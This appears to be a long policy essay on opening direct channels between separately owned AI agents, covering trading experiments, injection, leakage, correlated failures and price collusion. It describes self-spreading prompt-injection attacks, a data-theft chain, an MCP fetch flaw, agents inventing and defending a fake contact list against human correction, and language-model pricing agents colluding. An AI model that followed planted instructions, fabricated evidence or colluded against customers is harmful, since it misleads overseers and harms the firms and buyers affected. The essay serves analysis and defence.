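Unlike the experiments above, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and real owners. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded for a week in a Slack channel without checking back with anyone. The agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the owners exchanged the goods in person. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

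One employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which asking him first would have prevented. Anthropic says the lack of human approval doesn't reflect how it thinks agents should operate in the real world.

Project Deal is good evidence that agents can complete small trades that people would not get round to. It provides little evidence about separately governed agents, because one company chose the participants, supplied every agent and could have stopped the experiment at any time. The agents also had no commercial reason to deceive each other.

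A negotiation can create value or just move it from one side to the other. Both sides can gain if an agent sells a bicycle that would otherwise have rusted in a garage, but if it gets $5 more for a bicycle that would have sold anyway, the buyer loses $5. Walmart's average saving of 3% may partly be a transfer from its suppliers, since they receive less when Walmart pays less. The stronger argument for these negotiations is that many contracts would otherwise not be negotiated at all, because no buying department has time to talk to 2,000 small suppliers.

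*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports the results of 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and the buyer knew more than the seller about customer demand. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the highest joint profit available.

The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds, while economic theory recommends 1.25. If delay is expensive, the extra rounds waste between 21% and 34% of the possible profit. Liang and Xu treat this case as a stress test, and the loss is less worrying if a round between two agents takes only seconds.

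Loss-making contracts are a greater concern. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards that companies normally add. A short program that calculates the profit before the agent can accept would catch most of these errors and would work on any kind of channel.

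Simple price bargaining may not need a language model. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers exchanged only numbers and a central program then paired them. They compared nine language models with the two strongest conventional or specially trained negotiating programs. The language models lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. The largest had 72 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show how today's best models would do. The researchers also work for a freight technology company. Still, the experiment suggests that a fixed-format link would be enough when only price is left to settle.

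### Stronger and weaker agents

Project Deal included a second experiment that Anthropic didn't reveal to participants until the end. The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are fairly large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

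The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice. They rated their deals 4.06 for fairness on a seven-point scale, where 4 is perfectly balanced, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively did no better than the rest once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices.

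In Liang and Xu's bargaining experiments, the company that made a model often mattered more than how capable the model was. Replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini reduced the buyer's share of the profit only from 37.9% to 35.2%. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers kept an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27%. A firm could therefore buy a very capable model and still get poor terms when it sells.

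Other benchmarks also give mixed results. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results, except within Google's Gemini series. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models bargained with scripted suppliers and received a score for how much of the available price range they kept. Accepting the first quote scored 0.50, while the models scored from 0.596 to 0.811. The choice of model affected the score about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style did.

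*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) may help explain why more capable agents don't always get better terms. The agents in its experiments were good at working out what the other side wanted, but they often failed to ask for anything valuable in return. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreement, so a weaker agent that opens with an ambitious price might do reasonably well against a stronger one.

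Restricting the agents to numbers doesn't remove these inequalities. When Liang and Xu tried it, the share of profit going to GPT-5-mini's buyers rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's two stronger tiers shifted in favour of sellers. Published prices would do more, because they leave nothing to bargain over. Human contact isn't an obvious remedy either, since people also differ in how well they negotiate. The new risk is that a small firm could get slightly worse terms in thousands of deals and not easily find out, because it can't see how the other side's agent works and its own agent reports each deal as a success.

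### Pooled detection of threats

A criminal who moves money through five banks may look ordinary to each of them. The pattern becomes easier to see if the banks combine what they know. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested this with 13 international financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo (Swift, 2025).

The banks used federated learning, in which a shared model trains on each bank's data locally so that customer records never leave the bank. The model, trained on ten million artificial transactions, was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. In a separate test, the banks checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time.

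The result is encouraging, but Swift's announcement gives no false-alarm rate, and a system that catches twice as many frauds may be much less attractive if it also blocks many more honest payments. Real criminals also adapt in ways that artificial data may not capture. Swift planned a second round of tests with real transactions.

No agents talked to each other in this trial. The banks trained one model for one purpose, and Swift coordinated the work as an intermediary. The trial is therefore good evidence for sharing information and, if anything, supports using intermediaries. Direct contact could still help with questions that nobody planned for. For example, one bank's agent could request the reason another bank had released an unusual payment. Swift didn't test exchanges like this, and fraud investigators can already phone each other, although they can't do so for every suspicious payment.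 Governments might want something similar in a crisis, when a quick answer could clear up a misunderstanding.

### Less dependence on one platform

If any agent can contact any other, no single marketplace can decide who trades or charge whatever it likes for access. Roy and Das apply this idea to freight, where customers currently have to use whatever channel each carrier chooses. They imagine a customer describing a shipment once to an agent, which then requests prices from every carrier's agent at the same time and ranks the offers. A carrier that loses the ocean leg could still win the inland transport, so specialised firms might get business that now goes to companies selling the whole journey.

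Carriers have a reason to hesitate, because their prices would appear next to their rivals' on every shipment. Some services are also worth more as a package. In July 2026, IBM, where Roy and Das work, was still proposing to its customers that both sides use agents. Their article offers an argument but no data.

Roy and Das expect platforms to survive. They think only the largest shippers will run their own agents, while most others will connect to a shared service. Their eventual goal is a marketplace run by a neutral company that doesn't compete for the freight. A small shipper might therefore depend on whoever ranks the carriers instead of on the carriers' websites.

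Being open and being direct are also separate properties. Bansal and colleagues designed Magentic Marketplace so that any agent could find and contact any other, but every message went through a central server. Most firms may only need to be able to change intermediaries easily, as people can change email providers. A direct channel adds a fallback if every intermediary becomes too expensive or shuts a firm out. This advantage may depend more than any other on the channel being direct, but it has the least evidence behind it. Easy contact could also help competing sellers coordinate their prices, which would leave buyers no better off.

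### Would agents improvise channels anyway?

Some people defend approved channels on the grounds that agents may otherwise use worse ones. If the box maker refuses messages from customers' agents, the retailer's agent might fill in the box maker's online order form or email its sales desk. The box maker would then be dealing with an agent anyway, but without an Agent Card, proper credentials or a shared task record. It might also accept an order that nobody at the retailer had approved.

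Some evidence suggests that agents take these routes. Reid and colleagues observed that some customers already send agents to services designed for people. Hylak predicts that if agents constantly ask for approval, people will eventually turn the checks off, as some coding tools already allow.

Neither point shows that refusing an approved channel leads to more improvised contact. Customers may send agents to a website whether or not a better route exists. A proper test would compare how often similar agents improvise contact with and without an approved channel. Magentic Marketplace, Project Deal and BazaarBench all gave their agents an approved channel from the start, so they can't provide this comparison.

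An improvised route isn't always more dangerous than a direct link. A web form with fields for size, quantity and address gives an outside agent less freedom than an A2A message with free text and attachments. Email gives it about as much freedom as A2A, with weaker checks on who is writing. The argument for direct links is therefore strongest against a firm that bans them but lets its own agent read and answer the sales inbox. A firm that wants to limit contact with outside agents would have to restrict the inbox too.

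## What does isolation protect, and what is lost when a channel opens?

A firm that closes both its A2A address and its sales inbox to outside agents gives up some speed and some good deals. In return, outside text can't become instructions for its own agent, its secrets stay within the firm, other firms' failures don't spread to it, and no outside agent can misread its data. Opening a channel weakens all four protections to different degrees, and a narrow channel can preserve some better than others.

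### How instructions spread between agents

Prompt injection is more dangerous among connected agents, because the planted text can include an instruction to repeat it to the next agent. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack of this kind. Its text has four parts: an instruction to drop the agent's original task, a new task suited to the agent's tools, a running note to which each agent adds what it has found, and an instruction to pass the whole text on.

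In their data-theft test, the first agent read a web page, PDF or email that contained the planted text. It passed the text to an agent with access to a database, which added personal records to it. A third agent, which could write and run code, then sent the text and the records to the attacker. Only the first agent had read anything from outside. Shielding an agent from outside content therefore offers little protection if that agent accepts work from an unshielded one.

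Lee and Tiwari used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their success rates are out of date. Their self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history, because a single agent that failed to repeat the text stopped it from spreading. This is a fairly small benefit from limiting what each agent sees. GPT-4o ignored 66% of the attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but when it did follow one, it carried out the attacker's instructions more accurately.

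They also simulated a town where agents talked in random pairs and one agent started out infected with the planted text. The text reached everyone after 4.7 turns in a town of ten and after 6.3 turns in a town of twenty. It spread this well only when it also made the agents' memory software rate it as important. Otherwise it soon died out, so an agent that keeps little of what it reads is unlikely to spread such text.

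The more recent *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents. Four defences built into the system's design cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, which is still high if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, an attacker who made fifty would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a defence that stops one attempt will probably stop close copies of it too, so an attacker would have to keep changing the wording.

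In all these experiments, the researchers controlled every agent. A single owner can install all four defences everywhere, but when two firms open a channel between their systems, each can protect only its own side.

### Attempts on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) covers 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments collected between 28 and 31 January 2026. Riegler and Gautam found 506 injection attempts, which made up 2.6% of the posts. One account wrote 60 of these, nearly all copies of a post asking AI readers to upvote it and follow another account. A different account wrote 17 of the 28 comments that contained ready-made commands for agents to run. A few operators can therefore produce much of the hostile text that agents encounter.

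Later studies found higher rates. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found prompt injections in 10.07% of 137,014 items from the site. *No Agent’s Land* classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a broader category that included attempts to harvest passwords and other credentials. Most of the posts were benign. The studies used different definitions and periods, so the figures don't establish that the problem grew.

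Riegler and Gautam describe the manipulation techniques as effective, but a count of attempts can't show that they worked. In *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, a page from Simula, the Norwegian institute where both work, Riegler observes that people were manipulating the bots too. Some of the "AI-to-AI" hostility therefore came from people. This matters for understanding how agents behave, but less for a firm whose agent reads the posts.

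Reid and colleagues mention another weakness of the site, which let anyone edit an existing post without logging in. A firm could have checked and approved a post that someone then rewrote before the firm's agent read it.

### Requests that appear to come from a colleague

Findings from October 2026 showed how an outside instruction could reach systems that outsiders cannot contact directly. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, found MCP servers at several organisations that would fetch any web address an agent gave them without checking where it led. Anyone who could steer the agent could therefore choose what the server contacted, including systems on the organisation's internal network.

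Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed flaws of this type. Google's flaw had a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching content. One checked addresses against an approved list, but the other accepted any address. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

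Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, explains why such an instruction can travel further than the initial injection. The next component receives what looks like an ordinary request from a trusted internal agent, so it may check it less strictly than outside input. In May, Mohiuddin's *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) had made the more general argument that the designers of MCP, A2A and ANP each wrote their security rules as if no other protocol were running, so an attacker may enter through one protocol and reach capabilities that only another provides.

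In the box order, an attacker might compromise the box maker's agent and use it to send the retailer's agent a link to a "revised drawing". The retailer's agent passes the link to an internal tool for fetching documents. The link leads to a page on the retailer's own network, and the tool fetches it because the request came from inside. The retailer's agent then quotes part of the page in its reply. The retailer's agent and tool have both done their normal jobs, but the box maker's agent now has part of a page that it could not have opened itself.

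Mohiuddin reported weaknesses rather than break-ins, so the findings show that the route exists but not how often anyone uses it. Closing the A2A channel would remove one way in, but the faulty tool would still be there, and the retailer's agent could pick up the same link from a web page or an email.

### Secrets that nobody can recall

A retailer can often pay to cancel a mistaken order for boxes, but it can't take back a customer record it has shared with another firm's agent. That agent may already have stored the record, summarised it or passed it to someone else. The customer's consent doesn't automatically cover those uses, and recipients aren't automatically bound by the retailer's confidentiality obligations.

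Agents can leak information even when nobody attacks them. Reid and colleagues explain that developers train most language models to talk to one user at a time, so the models don't reliably keep track of what each of several parties is allowed to know. They cite tests by Mireshghallah and others in which models summarising meetings between several parties leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even with explicit privacy instructions. Yang and others found that models also become worse at withholding information as a conversation gets longer. A firm that tests its agent with a few short exchanges may therefore underestimate how much it will leak over a month of negotiation.

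Details that seem harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Suppose the retailer's agent mentions a second delivery address in March, asks about larger boxes in May and wants a faster turnaround in June. The box maker could work out that the retailer is expanding and can't easily wait, and raise its price. Reid and colleagues warn that many agents could combine leaks like these in ways that no individual firm would notice.

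Human buyers also let information slip, and an order for ten thousand boxes reveals something about the retailer's plans however it arrives. As long as the firms trade, isolation can reduce this leakage but not eliminate it. Agents differ from human buyers mostly in how much they can send. A buyer might send the box maker five emails in a week, while an agent could answer five hundred questions in an afternoon, perhaps without anyone at the retailer ever reading the answers. A fixed-format message helps a good deal because it has no field for an upcoming sale, but information can still leak if the format includes a field for notes.

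### Outputs as training material

An agent can also give away some of its ability through proper answers. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web reported, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026), that three US security agencies had on 8 September 2026 accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale".

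Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. People disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, according to one unnamed US official, Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

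The accusations are a better argument for controlling access to valuable models than for keeping agents apart. A developer that wants to distil a model needs many outputs, preferably responses to questions it has chosen, and can collect them as an ordinary customer. Banning direct channels between agents would not prevent this.

Opening a direct channel is riskier when an agent has expertise that its owner doesn't sell separately. Suppose the box maker is unusually good at pricing awkward jobs. A2A hides its pricing method, but each quote reveals a little about the prices that method produces. A rival posing as a customer could request thousands of quotes and train a model to imitate them without ever buying a box. Limiting the number of free quotes would slow this down. Isolation would prevent it completely, but the box maker would lose any business that came through the channel. Isolating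 a model that a laboratory hasn't released to anyone sacrifices much less, because the model has no customers yet.

### When one failure becomes two

Separate systems can serve as backups for each other. If one pharmaceutical wholesaler's ordering system breaks down, hospitals can buy from another wholesaler, unless the same problem has stopped both.

In a hypothetical example, two wholesalers' systems each have a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year, for unrelated reasons. Without a channel, the chance that both fail that year is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%.

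Now suppose that they open a channel, and that a failure in either system has a 30% chance of crossing to the other. Both systems can still fail separately, but there are now two more ways to lose both: the first fails and brings down the second, or the second fails and brings down the first. The total is:

0.01² + 2 × (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.30) = 0.00604

Both now fail in about 0.6% of years, or some sixty times as often. The result depends heavily on how easily failures cross:

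| Chance that a failure crosses | Chance that both fail in a year | Compared with no channel |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1 time |
| 1% | 0.03% | 3 times |
| 10% | 0.21% | 21 times |
| 30% | 0.60% | 60 times |

The channel looks much less dangerous to each wholesaler, whose own chance of failure rises only from 1% to about 1.3%. That might be an acceptable risk in exchange for faster trade. The hospitals bear most of the extra risk, because they suffer when both wholesalers fail, and they have no part in the decision. The comparison may even understate the channel's danger, because two unrelated failures in one year could be months apart, while a failure that spreads through the channel will often stop both systems at once.

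However, the sixtyfold increase assumes that the systems would fail independently without a channel. Suppose that a fifth of each system's failures came from a cause that always makes both fail, such as a fault at a shared supplier. Both would then fail in about 0.21% of years without a channel and 0.68% with one, so the channel would make joint failure only about three times as likely. The example also leaves out any benefit from the channel, such as an early warning that lets the second wholesaler protect itself.

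It is hard to find a realistic estimate of the chance that an error will cross from one separately governed system to another. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva pointed out that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents affect each other. Most evidence about errors passing between agents still comes from systems with one operator.

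Reid and colleagues describe one such case from the AI Village, a public experiment that puts agents built on different companies' models in a shared digital environment. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for the list, while people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

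The mistake spread among these agents even though nobody attacked them and they used models from different companies. The file also swayed the agents more than people's corrections did, which is discouraging for two firms that plan to rely on a person stepping in when something goes wrong.

### Failures that need no channel

Systems can also fail together without exchanging anything. Reid and colleagues cite research by Kim and others on more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from different companies therefore provide some independent checking, but less than their number suggests.

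A retailer and a box maker may use the same model without knowing it, since neither can see inside the other's agent. If the retailer's agent misreads an unusual contract clause, the box maker's agent may well misread it in the same way and confirm the error. Isolation would send the contract through people, who at least make different mistakes, though it wouldn't change how either agent reads the clause.

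Mohiuddin's findings about MCP are another example of shared failure. In May, he predicted that if the problem was structural, teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. The later reports from a technology company, a bank and a national government fit that prediction. Stanciuc reports that JPMorgan had adapted its server from an AWS project, but that project never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so JPMorgan didn't inherit the flaw. An attacker who learned to exploit the flaw at one organisation could have tried it at the others, even if their agents had never been in contact.

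Shared signals can have a similar effect. In the flash crash of 2010, interactions between high-frequency trading programs contributed to a 15-minute collapse that temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the US stock market. These programs, which were not language models, could affect each other without sending messages. Each could respond to prices the others had helped move, and its own trades then moved the prices again.

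Reid and colleagues imagine something similar in a market such as household energy. Thousands of customers' agents notice that one supplier has cut its price slightly, and all switch to it. The supplier can't cope with the demand and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next supplier, which does the same. No agent has contacted another, and each has made a sensible choice for its own user.

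The flash crash is therefore a useful precedent for fast systems that react to one another, but a weaker argument against direct channels, because banning messages between traders' programs would have left the price feed in place. A price is about as narrow as a fixed-format message can be, yet it can cause many systems to fail together if they act on it at once. The main additional danger of a direct channel is that it can carry a particular error from one firm to another that would never have made that error on its own.

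### The same field with two meanings

Suppose the box maker's agent reports a "capacity" of 10,000 boxes a week, meaning everything its factory can produce. The retailer's agent reads this as the number available to the retailer and schedules a promotion around it. The message is correctly formatted and both agents are working, but the boxes won't arrive. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure because each agent acts on its own interpretation of the same information. They add that a hostile agent could exploit the difference.

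People inside a single firm also misread each other's data, but they share a boss who can decide what "capacity" means. Two firms have to settle the meaning by agreement, and the technical standards provide little help. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) traces the problem to FIPA-ACL, a language for software agents from 2002. A message could name the vocabulary it used, but agents with different vocabularies had no way to reconcile them. A2A and MCP are much lighter but still don't provide a way to do this.

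*Beyond Message Passing* (2026) finds the same looseness in A2A's basic structure, where agents may interpret even a field such as "metadata" differently. The paper also argues that agents often can't tell a lost message from a refusal or outdated information. This is a little harsh because A2A has a status for rejected tasks, but a retailer that gets no reply still has to guess why.

Misinterpreted data can do more damage than missing data. *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems* (2026) reviews research on digital twins, which are software models of factories and other physical systems. It gives the example of an assembler that depends on a supplier's data. The assembler's system can pause or ask if it detects that the supplier's capacity is unknown, but if it has the wrong number, it "plans with confidence". A channel that fills every gap with a plausible figure may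 therefore leave a firm worse off than having no channel.

The meaning of a field can also change after the firms have agreed on it. If the box maker starts reporting only its spare capacity, the figure might fall from 10,000 to 4,000. The retailer's agent can't tell from the number alone whether a machine has broken, the box maker has changed its sales policy or the field now means something else. The agent might guess correctly and adjust, but one firm would then in effect be rewriting the agreement without the other. Someone has to decide who may approve the new interpretation and on what evidence.

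Firms could prevent much of this by defining their terms together, but they have struggled to do this before. *Toward Agentic AI-Ready Workflows in Built Environment Organizations* (2026) cites IFC, a shared data format for buildings that fell short of its promise for decades, largely for economic reasons. The whole construction industry would benefit from shared definitions, but each firm has to pay for its own share of the work, and firms that cooperate on one project may never work together again. The retailer and a regular supplier have more reason to make the effort than the retailer and a stranger from a public listing.

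Fixed-format messages help less with misunderstandings than with injection. A field that accepts only a number keeps out hidden commands, but it also excludes qualifications such as "10,000 a week, before other customers' orders". Free text could clear up the misunderstanding, but it is much easier to abuse. Firms that choose a narrow format for security therefore need to define their terms more carefully before they connect.

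### Is isolation already a fiction?

Some people would reply that isolation has already gone, because agents read web pages, forum posts and emails that other agents increasingly write. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on tools published for MCP, which found that the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. On this view, refusing A2A does little to isolate an agent that can still browse the web.

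An agent that reads outside content or uses shared tools can be exposed to attacks even if its owner bans direct channels to other agents. Lee and Tiwari's attack began with an ordinary web page or email. A firm that has checked its own agents carefully can also bring in problems through a tool that many other firms' agents use.

Having a person carry the messages doesn't always restore the protection either. Harmless-looking text can contain malicious instructions that are completely invisible to people (Fortune, 2026). If an employee forwards the box maker's PDF to the retailer's agent, any hidden instructions go with it. The employee can avoid this by reading the PDF and typing in only a quantity, a price and a date.

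Still, an attacker who plants text on a web page usually has to wait for the right agent to find it, and may never learn whether the attack worked. Over a direct channel, the attacker can choose the target, read its replies and try again with better wording. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls injection a structural risk in agent networks, because one bot's output constantly becomes another's input. A browsing agent can treat most of what it finds as background, but an agent on a channel has to act on some of the other side's requests for the channel to be useful.

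This difference disappears if the browsing agent can send information out freely. In the data-theft test, the last agent sent the records to an address on the internet. A firm that wants its agent only to read therefore also has to control outgoing traffic, including the web addresses the agent requests, since an address can contain stolen data.

A web page also can't accept an order or agree to a price on another firm's behalf. If the retailer's agent picks up a false claim from a website, the retailer may still catch the error before it commits to anything. Once two agents can bind their owners over a direct channel, the same error can lead to a contract within seconds. Withholding the authority to make contracts protects the retailer even if its agent has unrestricted access to the web.

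Firms can expose some of their systems more than others. A retailer could let one agent read the web but not buy anything, and have a separate ordering system that accepts only a few checked fields from it, such as a quantity and a delivery date. Someone could still manipulate the first agent, but could only affect the ordering system through those fields. A false quantity could pass the checks, so the retailer would still want a limit on order sizes.

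The reply is therefore strongest against a firm that gives one agent a browser, an inbox and a company credit card, and then refuses A2A on security grounds. It is much weaker against a power plant whose control system takes in a few measurements and never reads a web page. Connecting an outside agent to that system would remove real protection, for a connection the plant's operators don't need.

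## Could the systems collude, and would a ban on channels prevent it?

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement, and there is fairly good evidence that pricing software does this. Closing direct channels between two box makers' agents therefore might not stop them from overcharging a retailer, even though it would stop them from agreeing to do so.

Separately governed agents collude when they coordinate to benefit their own principals at someone else's expense, usually their customers'. Reid and colleagues use "collude", like "negotiates", to describe behaviour, not intent. In an open agreement, one agent proposes a price and the other accepts it. In tacit convergence, the agents exchange no messages, but each watches the other's prices and keeps its own high because cutting them would be unprofitable. In hidden signalling, agents coordinate through messages that look innocent to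 anyone who checks them.

### How two sellers can collude without a message

Suppose two firms make identical boxes at a cost of $1.00 each. Customers buy 10,000 boxes a week in total from whichever firm is cheaper, and split their orders equally when the prices are the same. At a competitive price of $1.10, each firm sells 5,000 boxes and earns $500 a week. If both charged $1.50, each would earn $2,000.

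If both charge $1.50, either firm can cut its price to $1.40 and take all the orders. It then earns 10,000 × $0.40, or $4,000, while its rival earns nothing. A firm that expected to sell only once would make the cut. But these firms set prices every week, so the rival can respond:

| What happens | First firm's profit in week 1 | In each later week | Over ten weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both firms stay at $1.50 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
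| The first firm cuts to $1.40 and the rival matches it from week 2 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| The first firm cuts to $1.40 and both charge $1.10 from week 2 | $4,000 | $500 | $8,500 |

The cut loses money whether the rival matches it or starts a price war. Both firms can work this out from prices alone, so they may stay at $1.50, and their customers would then pay $4,000 a week more than they would at the competitive price.

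This depends on how quickly the rival reacts. If the rival took three weeks to match the cut, the first firm would earn 3 × $4,000 + 7 × $2,000, or $26,000, and undercutting would pay. Software that checks competitors' prices all day removes that delay. The firms also have to expect to keep selling in the future. If both knew that the tenth week was the last, each would gain by undercutting in that week, because the other could no longer respond.

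### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that uses machine learning became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied the software's effect on stations' margins, which are roughly what they keep after paying for fuel and tax.

No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. According to a summary by two of the four researchers (Clark and Ershov, 2023), the team tracked four measures: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of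 stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may also have better managers, who could raise margins even without the software. The team therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of whether head office supported it. A head office decision should have little to do with the manager of any one station.

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but stations with no local competitor gained nothing. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none did. If the gains had come only from better demand prediction, stations without competitors should have gained too. Where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, much like the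 matching box maker.

These percentages refer to margins, not pump prices. In the team's 2020 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, whose estimates were lower and have since been replaced, a 12% rise in margins came to about 1.5 cents a litre, or 75 cents on a 50-litre tank. In that draft, margins started to rise only about a year after adoption, which suggests that the software gradually learned not to undercut.

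An important gap in the study is that nobody could see which software each station used, so some competitors may have bought the same product, and a shared supplier could have coordinated their prices. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that any company had behaved anti-competitively. But the stations did not need a channel between them, because Germany's price-disclosure rules already let software follow every competitor's prices.

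### Pricing agents built on language models

The German software needed data and time to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could reach high prices without that training. They gave each of two simulated firms its own GPT-4 agent and told it in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. In each round, an agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions didn't mention that the competitor was a computer.

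The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and each run lasted 300 rounds. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated that profit came first, the firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist that owned both would have. Prices were considerably lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. A firm could therefore push its agent towards collusion with a sentence that looks harmless to its lawyers.

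To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers returned to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that reasoning about price wars affects prices, but such reasoning is probably only part of the explanation, since just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. Fish and colleagues later got similar results with GPT-5.2.

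*Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes a small pilot of the same market with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. Three of the five markets settled into collusion within 30 rounds, and the other two stayed above $1.93. Prices that high reduce the sellers' own profits, so some apparent collusion may just be bad pricing. Replacing one of the agents didn't restore competition, because new agents started near the price ceiling in their instructions.

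Other experiments suggest that this kind of collusion is harder to sustain in markets with more firms. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents that took future profits into account raised prices 36% above the competitive level, but four raised them only 11% above it and five only 3%. The box example shows one reason. If five firms shared the market at $1.50, each would earn $10,000 over ten weeks. A firm that cut its price to $1.40 would earn $11,200, even if all the others matched that price from the second week.

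The two papers reached different results when competitors used different kinds of software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that coordination broke down completely when a language model faced an older type of learning algorithm, while Fish and colleagues' results held when their firms used different pricing agents. A regulator therefore can't assume that having a variety of suppliers will keep prices competitive.

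Agents may also avoid competing altogether. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between them.

### What US competition law covers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies only if firms have made some kind of agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that similar prices are not enough to prove one, because firms that each respond sensibly to the market may end up charging the same. Plaintiffs need more, such as evidence that a firm acted against its own interests. If the two box makers reached $1.50 just by watching each other, they would probably be within the law.

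Shared software is harder to classify. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors coordinate through a common partner, such as a supplier, instead of contacting each other. Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that the hotels did this through Rainmaker, a pricing program from Cendyn. They say the hotels sent Rainmaker their current private prices and occupancy figures, the program combined them and recommended room rates, and the hotels charged the recommended rate 90% of the time.

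A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement between the hotels. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reinstated it. The judges decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a finding of price-fixing.

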